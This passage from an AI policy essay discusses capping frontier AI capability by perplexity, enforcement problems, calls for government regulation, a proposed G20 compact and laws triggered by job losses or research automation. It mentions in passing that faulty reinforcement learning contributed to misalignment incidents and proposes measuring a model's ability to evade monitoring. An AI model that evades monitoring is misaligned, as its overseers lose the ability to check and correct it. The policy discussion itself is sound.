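Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training in a way that worsened the score but left the model just as capable. A limit that applied only to pretraining would also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may carry a higher risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

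Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the best models' capability (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for frontier models, but if it does, a limit would at most stretch a doubling time of 3.6 months to about seven. An 18-month law would then span 2.6 doublings instead of five, a useful slowdown but far from a halt.

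OpenAI intended perplexity as one measure among several, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using it alone. He would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions seem right, although they are harder to measure than perplexity and companies can more easily dispute the results.

Measurement is also easier than setting and enforcing a limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, say who would check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone loses ground to the rest. OpenAI says that pausing work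 on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Governments could remove that penalty by binding everyone. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's September essay, arguing that outside monitors can't restrain AI companies as bank regulators restrain banks, because only the regulators can impose serious sanctions. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by proposing that governments be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. In a July letter, more than 1,100 AI company employees also asked for government help. Some critics of the letter suspected that the companies wanted rules that suited them, and others thought the signatories naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

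International agreement would address the worry about China but would take longer. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British law. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow about twelvefold between the announcement and the end of 2027. If leaders signed the compact then, each country would still have to turn the principles into rules.

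### Laws that take effect on a trigger

A legislature can avoid part of this delay by passing a law now that applies only when some measurement crosses a threshold. Imagine that employers start cutting 100,000 more jobs a month than usual and statisticians need three months to confirm it. If lawmakers then spend 18 months on a support scheme, employers will have cut 2.1 million extra jobs before it begins. The figure is 300,000 if the scheme is already law and starts automatically.

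Reason's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI companies should help build such triggers and supply data on AI use and job losses, instead of promoting grand plans for redistribution. The people affected could then use good information to negotiate the eventual bargain. This division of labour is sensible, provided someone outside the companies can check the data.

A trigger based on the unemployment rate would have monthly data but would miss a slow decline in hiring. The entry-level share of job advertisements is a more sensitive measure. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, this share was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. A trigger could use both measures.

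A policy trigger doesn't always have to depend on showing that AI caused the job losses. If a recession triggers extra unemployment benefits, the money still goes to people who need it. But a trigger for a tax on AI would need to, because a false alarm would punish companies for job losses they didn't cause. Economists may need years to separate AI's effect from other causes.

For frontier AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both may be close. METR's November estimate is one doubling short of a two-week project, a length AI would reach in about March 2027 at the recent rate. For software that is easy to check, Ryan Greenblatt's estimates suggest that AI passed the two-week mark months ago. A usable trigger would therefore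 have to specify the kind of project and the success rate.

Another problem with the research trigger is that the companies hold the evidence and have a reason to stay below the threshold. Anthropic, for example, used its own models' ratings to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. Sarma and colleagues want independent evaluators to track capabilities continuously, because yearly assessments would be too slow if dangerous capabilities arrive this decade.
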